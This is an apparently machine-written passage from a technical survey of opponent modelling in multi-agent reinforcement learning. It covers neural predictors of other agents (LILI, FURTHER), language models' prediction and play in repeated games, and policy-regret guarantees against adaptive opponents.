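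A larger test uses 43 programs from two rock-paper-scissors tournaments in the early 2000s. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) scores a player by its average margin over 1,000 throws and by its worst average loss to any single program. The best program, Greenberg, won by 288 throws on average and lost by fewer than 4 to its most successful opponent. It keeps many predictors of the opponent's next move and uses the strategy that would have worked best so far, so it doesn't need a realistic model of how the opponent thinks.

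Lanctot and colleagues also measured how predictable the programs were, which nobody had done for the lemonade entrants. A neural network trained on games among 30 of the programs predicted 69.1% of their moves. It predicted 55.7% of moves in games among the other 13, compared with 33% for random guessing, so what it had learned about some opponents helped it predict others.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at writing programs for the same contest. The method repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far and asks the model to write one that beats it. The version with the best overall result won by 160 throws on average and lost by 38 to its most successful opponent.

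Another version used AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many small changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well. Its worst loss was smaller, at 25 throws, but its average margin was only 50. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the training opponents. Weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so new programs learn to withstand strong opponents but have few weak ones to learn to exploit.

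## Neural network predictions of other agents' responses

A count table is useful only if situations recur. In air hockey, the puck almost never has exactly the same position and speed twice, so nearly every triplet count would be 0 or 1. A neural network can replace the table. It uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the situation into a probability for each possible outcome. It uses the same weights for every situation, so training on one situation also changes its predictions for similar ones.

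The input is usually some recent history $h_t$. The outcome $y_t$ is either the next state or the other agents' next actions. Training adjusts the weights $\phi$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\phi)=-\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t\mid h_t)$$

which is high when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. If the gate opens on 30 of 40 pushes in one situation, the loss is $-30\log p-10\log(1-p)$, and it is smallest at $p=0.75$. A flexible enough network therefore reproduces the ratio of counts where there is plenty of data, and fills in the gaps elsewhere.

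An agent can use these predictions to simulate the future and plan, or it can feed them to its policy as an extra input. When the other agents change, it can retrain the network's weights or rely on the history in the network's input. For example, a network trained with both helpful and resting partners may lower its forecast of help after a few failed pushes, with no change to its weights.

### Inferring a strategy from the last encounter

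Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, assumed that an opponent keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may change it before the next, depending on what happened. Their method, LILI, trains two networks together. The encoder compresses the agent's states, actions and rewards from the last encounter into eight numbers, $z$. The decoder takes $z$, the current state and the agent's action, and predicts the next state and reward in the new encounter. It can predict well only if $z$ contains whatever the last encounter reveals about the opponent's next strategy, so the encoder can learn to represent strategies without labels.

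The decoder is an induced transition function with $z$ as an extra input. The policy also receives $z$, along with the state. The agent improves the policy from rewards using soft actor-critic, a standard method, and does not plan with the decoder.

Xie and colleagues tested LILI on two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked a shot, and the blocker could not see where the striker was aiming. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. Soft actor-critic alone learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots. LILI stopped 91%, which it could hardly have done without predicting where the striker would aim.

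A second comparison separates predicting an opponent from influencing it. The blocker earned a bonus for blocks on the left. A short-sighted version of LILI, which maximised its reward in the current encounter only, faced shots spread evenly over left, middle and right. The full version, which maximised discounted reward across encounters, got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. The average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.15 per encounter.

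### Including the others' learning in the state

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who learn by reinforcement may not have such predictable strategies. These opponents can also change after every step, not just between encounters. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with them by adding their policies to the state. In an active Markov game, each agent has policy parameters $\theta$, which set its action probabilities, and an update rule $U$, which changes $\theta$ after each step. For agent $i$, the transition function becomes

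$$\Pr(s',\theta_{-i}'\mid s,\theta_{-i},a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s;\theta_{-i})\;T(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s')\;U_{-i}(\theta_{-i}'\mid\theta_{-i},\tau_{-i})$$

where $\tau_{-i}$ is what the others experienced in that step. For the partner who learned to stop pushing the gate, the parameters are its two estimates. An agent that knew them could foresee which rest would make the partner stop. Transitions that look non-Markov to an independent learner become Markov once the state includes what the others have learned.

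Kim and colleagues also replace discounted reward with the average reward over an endless game. This matters when influencing another agent takes a long time. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players earn points only if they choose the same concert, and each prefers a different one. Suppose the agent earns 2 points a step for Bach together, 1 for Stravinsky together and 0 otherwise, and its partner is a Q-learner that starts out choosing Stravinsky. If the agent insists on Bach, it earns nothing until the partner switches. With discounting, a wait of $k$ steps is worthwhile only if $2\gamma^k>1$, which allows at most 6 steps when $\gamma=0.9$ and 68 when $\gamma=0.99$. With average reward, any finite wait is worthwhile, so the agent can wait too long in a short game. Over 100 rounds, insisting on Bach earns more than settling for Stravinsky only if the partner switches within 49.

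An agent usually cannot see the other agents' parameters, so Kim and colleagues' program, FURTHER, infers a summary of their strategies instead. An encoder updates this summary after every step, and a decoder uses it and the state to predict the other agents' actions. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises abrupt changes in the summary. That penalty suits opponents that learn gradually, but it could slow the agent's response to one that changes strategy suddenly.

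FURTHER consistently got the Q-learner to choose Bach, while LILI often settled for Stravinsky. Raising LILI's discount factor towards 1 did not help, because its learning became unstable. In simulated sumo wrestling between two ant-like robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of the time against LILI and 63.9% against a method that assumes its opponents will not change. A version of FURTHER that predicts the average action of nearby agents also beat its LILI counterpart in a battle with 25 agents on each side. LILI also models how opponents change, so FURTHER's advantage probably comes largely from considering longer-term outcomes. But rewards and win rates do not measure how accurately either method predicted other agents' behavior.

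The theory behind FURTHER assumes that every agent has some chance of moving from any policy to any other, so the starting point stops mattering in the long run. Grim trigger breaks this assumption because it never returns to cooperation.

### Inferring the other player during the game

More recent designs use sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of agents that decide with such a model, which predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. Since the others act on their expectations of the agent, it has to forecast itself to forecast them. It can also treat its own choice as evidence of what others will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can expect the copy to choose whatever it chooses, so it cooperates,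 although defection is the standard game-theoretic solution. The predictions become accurate even while the others are learning, provided the agent initially gave some probability to the true description of itself and its surroundings, a condition that a trained network may not meet.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, built a small program inspired by this theory and tested it in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It works as follows:

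1. A network with a memory reads the observation, reward and action from each round and learns to predict the next ones.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to simulate 15 rounds after each possible action $a$. The average total reward is its estimate $\hat Q(h,a)$.
3. It chooses an action with probability proportional to $p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(h,a)}$, where $p(a\mid h)$ is the network's prediction of its own action.
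4. After 20,000 games, it resets the weights and retrains the network on all the games so far.

Weis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so each improvement is small. If the network predicts that the agent will cooperate half the time, and cooperation earns 10 points more in the simulations, the probability of cooperating rises only to 0.525. The retrained network predicts this improved behaviour, and the improvements accumulate over 30 rounds of retraining.

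This network's input also includes the history of the current game, so it can learn different predictions for different kinds of partner. Retraining on old games therefore need not repeat the mistake of averaging over a partner's helpful and unhelpful periods. Old games stay useful as long as the same history still leads to the same response.

Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that reacted to the previous round with randomly chosen probabilities. The learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple programs or told the learners at the start which opponent they faced.

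A learner that has to work out its opponent's strategy also adapts to it, which lets another learner pressure it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two learners both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Learners that already know who they face don't need to adapt this way, so better information about opponents led to a worse outcome. A standard learner that did not predict its opponents' moves also learned to cooperate when it trained with the same mixture of opponents. The variety of opponents therefore seems to have mattered more than explicit prediction.

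| Design | Network's input | What it predicts | How the agent uses it | What changes when an opponent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The last encounter | States and rewards in the next encounter | Summary goes to the policy | The summary, after each encounter |
| Kim and colleagues | The old summary and the latest step | Others' actions | Summary goes to the policy | The summary, after each step |
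| Weis and colleagues | The game so far | Observations, rewards and its own actions | Simulates 15 rounds | The network's memory each round, and its weights at each retraining |

### Language models that predict before they choose

Language models can often predict another player's moves from a written record of the game, without any training for that game, but they don't always act on the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, a model from 2023, played ten rounds of a game like Bach or Stravinsky. It earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite option, 7 when both chose the other, and none when they chose differently. Its partner alternated between the two options. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, yet it kept choosing its favourite. That strategy averages 5 points a round,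 whereas alternating with the partner averages 8.5.

GPT-4 began alternating in round 5 when prompted to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this instruction. In the coordination game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, people scored significantly higher against the version that predicted first.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured prediction and play separately. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that never changed their move. It predicted 96.8% of the moves correctly but played little better than at random. Even when told the opponent's next move, the newer Llama 3 70B fell 0.24 points a round short of the best possible score, about three times the shortfall of a simple learner that counted past moves.

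The opposite also happened. A small reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, played very well against unchanging opponents although many of its predictions were wrong:

| Player | Game and opponent | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting learner | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
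| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Counting learner | Prisoner's dilemma, Tit-for-Tat | 98.0% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Prisoner's dilemma, Tit-for-Tat | 88.9% | 4.79 | 0.95 |

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used a simple formula to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the internal activity of three open models. The best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not reliably improve their scores. The opponents chose each action with fixed probabilities, so the estimate that the models failed to act on was close to a tally of past moves.

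Asking for a prediction can improve play even when the prediction is poor. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a 150-round game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The language models played the employee against an algorithm that anticipates how the employee will react.

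| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. The payoff may have risen because predicting first made the models less repetitive, which would help against an algorithm that exploits patterns in play. Across the models and a group of human players, those who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more.

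GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, averaged 26.6 without the extra instruction, about as much as people did. It also outplayed people at rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise found that leading models from 2025 beat fixed-rule programs at rock-paper-scissors more often than people did. They used AlphaEvolve to write short programs that imitate each player's choices. The best imitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best imitation of people. This may explain why Gemini won more, although a program can imitate a player's choices without working the same way inside.

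*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) provides more direct evidence by following a model's reasoning sentence by sentence during a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, the model's probability of defecting jumped only after it became confident that its opponent always cooperates, so the prediction seems to have guided the choice. Coordination may remain harder than exploiting an opponent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning techniques reliably help.

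### Long forecasts and unfamiliar opponents

As the simulation lemma shows, small prediction errors accumulate when an agent plans many steps ahead, and each extra opponent adds more errors. If a network predicts each of an opponent's moves with 95% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of predicting 15 moves in a row correctly. With two such opponents, the chance of predicting all 30 moves correctly is 21%. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly, which led to better choices than chaining one-step predictions.

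*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) describes a method for games with several opponents that uses some opponent models for more simulated steps than others. It accumulated less error than using every model throughout, and it needed less interaction with the real opponents than simulating without models. LILI and FURTHER largely avoid accumulating this error because they give their policies a summary of the opponent instead of simulating long games.

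Language models can also get worse at updating their estimates of an opponent as a real game goes on. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the models' internal estimates with the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. By round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, revised its estimates by about the right amount at first but too little later on.

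A low average error can hide rare, serious mistakes. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models forecast their opponents' next steps on an escalation scale where full nuclear war is 1,000. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression, and the models' forecasts were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments.

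Opponents unlike those in training cause a different kind of failure, as unfamiliar partners did in the Prediction Game. Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness when they switched their air hockey robot's opponent from a robot to a human. The full version of LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against the robot opponent's precise shots but often failed against people's less accurate ones.

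They therefore tested the short-sighted version against one human expert. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for soft actor-critic alone. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the expert followed the robot striker's rule of aiming away from the last block. The test therefore shows only that the predictions still worked when an opponent with the same strategy moved differently. For the full version, Xie and colleagues suggested training against a less precise robot.

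## What can be guaranteed against opponents who adapt

A learner can judge its play by how much more another policy would have earned. That amount depends on whether the opponents would have responded differently to that policy.

### External regret and policy regret

Suppose two players meet for $T$ episodes. In episode $t$ the learner follows policy $\pi^t$, and the opponent responds with policy $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$, which may depend on every policy the learner has used, including the current one. Let $V(\pi,\mu)$ be the reward the learner expects in one episode when it follows $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\mu$. External regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy against the responses the opponent actually gave:

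$$R(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)\Big]$$

Policy regret compares it with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start and the opponent had responded to that:

$$PR(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)\Big]$$

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) applies policy regret, which researchers had used for simpler problems, to stochastic games.

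The two measures can rank policies in opposite ways. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 5 and its victim 0, while mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1. The opponent plays grim trigger, so it cooperates until the learner's first defection and then always defects. A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or $T+4$ in all. One that always cooperates earns $3T$. If these two policies are the only ones to compare, the regrets are:

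| Learner's policy | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | $T+4$ | 0 | $2T-4$ |
| Always cooperate | $3T$ | $2T$ | 0 |

Over 100 rounds against grim trigger, the defector earns 104 points and the cooperator 300. The defector nevertheless has lower external regret, because defecting is the best reply once the opponent has started to defect, and the calculation does not account for the learner having provoked it. The cooperator has an external regret of 200 because defecting would have earned 5 points a round from an opponent that kept cooperating, although grim trigger would have allowed this only once.

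### Opponents that make low policy regret impossible

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for every learner, some opponent with unlimited memory makes policy regret grow in proportion to $T$. They build this opponent around the policy that the learner is most likely to use in the first episode. The opponent remembers only whether the learner used that policy. If the learner did, the opponent plays to hurt it for the rest of the game, and otherwise the opponent plays to help it. The learner therefore has a fixed chance of losing a constant amount in every later episode, and nothing it does after the first episode can help. The learner's external regret in this example is zero.

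Grim trigger does this to a learner that starts by defecting. A mirror-image opponent could punish first-round cooperation instead, so no opening move is safe against both. A learner that chooses its opening move by a coin flip would still have an average policy regret of at least $T-3$ against grim trigger.

The obvious remedy is to limit the opponent's memory. An opponent has memory $m$ if its response depends only on the learner's policies in the last $m$ episodes, including the current one. If each round is an episode, Tit-for-Tat has memory 2. But this definition excludes some opponents that seem just as simple, such as Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. Pavlov uses only the last joint action, but that includes its own last move, which depended on the joint action before it, and so on back to the first round. Changing any one of the learner's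 past moves would therefore change Pavlov's current move.

A learner can still do well against Pavlov. If the learner defects once by mistake, Pavlov defects in the next round, and the learner can restore cooperation by defecting again in that same round. A planner that uses the last joint action as its state can discover this. Unlimited memory in the theorem's sense is therefore harmful only if the learner cannot undo the effects of its early choices.

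Short memory alone is not enough, because the response rule itself may change. In the next result, the opponent ignores the learner altogether, so external and policy regret are the same. It has $L$ policies and secretly picks one for each episode. The learner then faces a known hard problem, in which nature secretly draws one of $L$ MDPs for each episode and the learner must find the policy that does best on average. Nguyen-Tang and Arora turn this problem into a game where the opponent's choice of policy replaces nature's draw. Some fixed order of draws must be at least as bad for the learner as the average order, so the opponent can simply follow that order. Regret is then at least proportional to

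$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^{L}}$$

in a game with $SA+S$ states, where the learner has $A$ actions. With $S=A=L=10$, the game has only 110 states, but the learner needs on the order of 10 billion episodes before its average regret becomes small. The regret bounds for changing environments in an earlier section avoid this by limiting the total amount of change.

Even if the opponent's response rule never changes and depends only on the learner's current policy, the learner may still have to find a good policy by guessing. In Nguyen-Tang and Arora's example, the game passes through the same states whatever the players do, and the learner earns a point only if the opponent takes a particular action at the end. The opponent takes that action only when the learner follows one secret policy. Every other policy earns nothing and gives no hint about the secret one, so the learner has to try them one at a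 time. With five states, two actions and four steps per episode, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about a million. Seeing the opponent's policy after every episode would not help, because the learner cannot infer from the opponent's response to one policy how it will respond to another.

### Opponents who respond consistently

To rule out passwords, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there, even if the policies differ elsewhere. For an opponent with a longer memory, the condition applies to sequences of policies.

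The learner can therefore learn about many policies at once. In the game with a million policies, it now needs to learn only how the opponent responds to each action in each state at each step, which is $4\times5\times2=40$ response distributions.

For an opponent that responds only to the current policy, their method works as follows:

1. The learner counts which state followed each joint action, and records what the opponent did wherever the learner chose a given action.
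2. For each of those situations, it keeps every distribution of opponent actions that fits the records reasonably well.
3. It computes an optimistic value for each of its policies, using the most favourable distributions it has kept and adding a bonus for joint actions it has rarely seen.
4. It plays the policy with the highest optimistic value for one episode and updates its records.

As in R-MAX, this optimism makes the learner explore. With $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, policy regret is at most of order

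$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2B\,T}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. In the small game, if the opponent has two actions, this is about $6{,}400+202\sqrt T$. A learner can lose at most 4 points per episode, so even without the hidden constants, the bound says nothing useful until about 5,300 episodes have passed.

The learner must see the state and the opponent's action at every step, but does not need to see the opponent's policy. The theorem assumes that the opponent, by contrast, knows the learner's whole policy in advance and responds to it. A real opponent usually has to infer that policy from the learner's actions.

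An opponent with a longer memory needs time to adjust to each new policy, so the learner should switch rarely. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second method plays each exploratory policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, then keeps playing it to collect data. After each round of exploration, it drops the policies that look clearly worse than the best. Policy regret still grows as $\sqrt T$, but the bound also contains $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a state and action at a given step. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, this factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some such dependence is unavoidable but have not proved it. Both methods also search through all the learner's policies, which is impractical in most games.

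Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent. That is plausible for an opponent that considers only the current step, but one that plans ahead can violate the condition. Suppose the opponent must choose between two doors, and the left door hides a prize that the learner will share under one policy and keep under another. Both policies do the same thing before the opponent chooses. An opponent that knows which policy it faces will go left if the learner will share and right otherwise. Its response at the doors therefore differs even though the learner's behaviour there is the same. The theorem allows small departures from consistency, with a bound that worsens in proportion to $T$, but a complete switch between doors is a large departure.

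### When the learner sees only part of the game

In many games, the learner cannot see the state or the opponent's actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to this case. Each player receives private signals about a hidden state, and the opponent uses a fixed rule to respond to the learner's last $m$ policies.

Arora replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. If two of the learner's policies give nearly the same probabilities for its next action after anything the opponent might have observed, the opponent must respond to them in nearly the same way. For example, if the limit on the opponent's sensitivity is 2 and the learner's action probabilities differ by 0.1 in total between two policies, the opponent's may differ by at most 0.2. Arora also reports a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025), which shows that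 without some condition of this kind, low policy regret is impossible even if the opponent has a short memory and its rule never changes.

The second main condition is that if two models of the game's rules differ in a way that matters, the difference must affect the learner's next $\kappa$ signals. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the learner considers.

To learn the rules and the responses separately, Arora splits each prediction into two parts. One gives the probability of what follows each possible action by the opponent, and the other gives the probability that the opponent takes that action. This resembles the joint table with a separate forecast, except that the learner now has to infer both parts from its own signals. The method proceeds in epochs, each devoted to one policy:

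1. The learner finds all models that fit its past data nearly as well as the best one does.
2. Among these, it picks the combination of model and policy that promises the highest reward.
3. It plays that policy for $m-1$ episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent can adjust.
4. It keeps playing the policy for at most $2^e$ more episodes in epoch $e$, but stops as soon as the new data show that the chosen model is wrong.

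Policy regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. Arora proves that no method can improve on this rate, using a game with nothing hidden and an opponent that always does the same thing. The learner only has to find the best of several options in this game, so the $\sqrt T$ rate does not come from the opponent's reactions.

Partial observation makes the other factors much larger. In the bound for games with finitely many states, one factor is multiplied by the product of the two players' numbers of signals each time $\kappa$ rises by one. With ten signals each, one extra step can make the regret bound ten times as large. The method must also find the best policy for models with hidden states, a problem with no known efficient solution even for a single agent that knows the model.

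The rule for stopping epochs early is essential. Suppose one option succeeds three times in four and all the others half the time, but the learner's initial estimates allow that an untried option could succeed seven times in eight. An optimistic learner will then choose any untried option over the best one. If epochs double in length, $\log_2 T+1$ options are enough for it to spend the whole game on bad ones, losing 0.25 per episode. In Arora's simulations of this game, the average loss stayed at 0.25 with fixed epochs but fell to 0.10 over 32,768 episodes when the learner could stop early.

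Arora also tested the method on handwritten digits. In each episode, a simulated opponent chose how likely each digit was to appear, and the learner chose among six fixed classification rules to identify the digit from a very coarse version of the image. The opponent favoured the digits that the last four rules the learner had used most often misclassified.

| Learner | Policy regret after 16,384 episodes |
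|---|---|
| Epochs with early stopping | 207 |
| Best-looking rule, with a random rule one time in ten | 987 |
| Epochs of fixed length | 1,844 |
| Random rule every time | 4,097 |

The learner that stopped early lost about 1.3% of the available points (one per episode). But the simulation favoured learners that rarely switch, because it deducted 0.15 from the reward whenever the last four rules were not all the same. The learner in the second row would trigger this deduction in about 29% of episodes, even after settling on a favourite rule. These deductions account for roughly 720 of the 987 points. The winning program also used practical settings and skipped the adjustment period, so the test does not check the theorem.

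Real learners often violate the smoothness condition. The learning partner at the gate, for example, switched abruptly from pushing to resting after a small drop in one of its estimates. A partner whose chance of pushing fell gradually with its estimate would come closer to meeting the condition. But it would still respond to what had happened, including luck, whereas the theorem requires a fixed response to the learner's policies.

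Learners also rarely forget everything after exactly $m$ episodes. Arora therefore covers opponents whose memory fades, so that each past policy counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. The learner then has to wait about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes after each switch. EA2's record of its rivals' moves fades in a similar way, with $\gamma=0.75$. In a 100-day Lemonade Stand game, the learner would have to wait about 21 days for every policy it tried. EA2 also changes roles abruptly, so it doesn't satisfy the smoothness condition.

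### Weaker aims

A learner that cannot rely on any of these assumptions can aim for the reward it can guarantee against every opponent. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) presents UCSG, a method for two-player zero-sum games. UCSG keeps a set of transition functions that fit its counts and assumes the one most favourable to the learner. Like R-MAX, it counts transitions separately for each joint action and plays the policy that maximises its worst-case reward under the assumed model. Its regret is the amount by which its total reward over $T$ steps falls short of the game's value over those steps. This regret grows as $\sqrt T$ if the game reaches every state reasonably quickly whatever the players do, and as $T^{2/3}$ if the learner can always reach every state but the opponent can delay it.

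The opponent may remember everything and change its rule at any time. If it always makes the most harmful response, the game's value is the right standard, because the best fixed policy earns exactly that. In the grim trigger example, however, the game's value is only 1 point a round, so a learner that always defects meets the standard but gives up the 2 additional points a round it could earn by cooperating.

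Another option is to assume that the other agent changes slowly. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose partner adapts in an unknown way. If the partner's policy changes between episodes by at most an amount proportional to $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, the learner's external regret grows no faster than $T^{1-3\alpha/7}$ for $\alpha$ up to 7/4. With $\alpha=1/2$, a partner could change by about 0.01 per episode over 10,000 episodes, enough to transform its policy many times. The learner would need about 25 times as many episodes to halve the bound on its average regret, compared with five times as many when $\alpha=1$.

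A partner that learns in small steps can satisfy this condition if its designer chooses a step size suited to the length of the game. The partner at the gate does not satisfy it, because it changes its action completely from one step to the next. External regret also does not account for the learner's influence on its partner, but in games with a suitable structure, low external regret guarantees the pair a certain share of the best possible joint reward.

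A learner can also re-estimate its model and plan again after each change, as TeamUP does. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) analyse this approach in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, for environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the learner's deployed policy. They look for a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it creates. A learner that reaches such a policy has no reason to change it when new data arrive.

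Stable policies are not always good. Against grim trigger, constant defection is stable because it leads the opponent to defect, and defection is then the best reply. Constant cooperation earns three times as much but is not stable, since a learner that sees only a cooperative opponent will estimate that defection would yield 5. Repeated replanning can therefore end in constant defection, as can learning with low external regret.

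It may also fail to settle at all, like the agent that kept alternating between chasing and staying. Mandal and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the learner's objective that discourages extreme policies. Suppose the chance of gaining a follower is $0.3-0.25x$, where $x$ is the share of rounds in which the agent stays. With such a term, the agent might set

$$x=0.5+2\,(p-1/9)$$

where $p$ is its latest estimate of the chance and 1/9 is the point at which the two actions are equally good. Starting from $x=0$, it moves to 0.88, 0.44, 0.66 and 0.55, and eventually settles near 0.585. At that point $p$ is about 0.15, so staying still looks better than chasing, and the agent gives up some reward for stability. If the factor in the formula were above 4 instead of 2, the policy would not settle.

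Mandal and colleagues prove convergence when the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the extra term is strong enough. They also assume that the environment responds only to the currently deployed policy, which again excludes opponents that are still reacting to an earlier one.

### When every player learns

If the other players are also learning, their policies may depend on the entire history of play. This violates the assumption in policy-regret theorems that opponents have limited memory, even if all players use the methods those theorems support. Another approach is to assume that everyone follows the same kind of learning rule and study where play ends up.

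Fictitious play, in which each player treats the others' strategies as fixed, converges in repeated two-player games with opposed interests. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that it also converges in repeated games where any number of players share the same reward. One proof for opposed interests adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best response. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads 75% of the time. The player who wants a match could earn 0.5 on average by always showing heads, and the other could earn 0.5 by always showing tails. Their current average payoffs sum to zero, so the total gain is 1. In a continuous-time version of fictitious play, this total always shrinks to zero, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

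Fictitious players must see their opponents' actions. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, remove this requirement for games with many states. Each of their agents sees only the state and its own reward, and it does not need to know what kind of game it is playing. It updates three things at different speeds:

- The agent quickly adjusts its estimate of what each of its actions is worth in each state.
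- More slowly, it shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimate, while continuing to explore at a fixed rate.
- Slowest of all, it revises its estimate of what each state is worth in the long run.

Agents update their action estimates faster than their policies, which reduces the problem of shifting transitions. The other agents' policies hardly change while an agent's estimates catch up with recent experience, so the agent faces a nearly stationary environment. Agents also make larger updates to the estimates for actions they rarely take. If an agent takes an action one time in ten, each outcome moves that action's estimate ten times as far as it would if the agent always took it.

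Donmez and colleagues prove that these agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests and in games where all players have the same reward. The remaining error is proportional to the exploration rate. The result assumes that play continues forever and that the agents keep reducing their step sizes at the prescribed rates. It does not cover an opponent that learns at a constant speed or switches strategy late in the game.

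Reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a good outcome. If two friends earn 10 points each for meeting at one café and 1 point each for meeting at another, always going to the worse café is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who use fictitious play defect from the first round, since defection is the best reply to any fixed strategy. They each earn 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

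The Lemonade Stand game belongs to neither class. Its three players split a fixed total, so their interests are not identical, but two of them can gain together at the third's expense.
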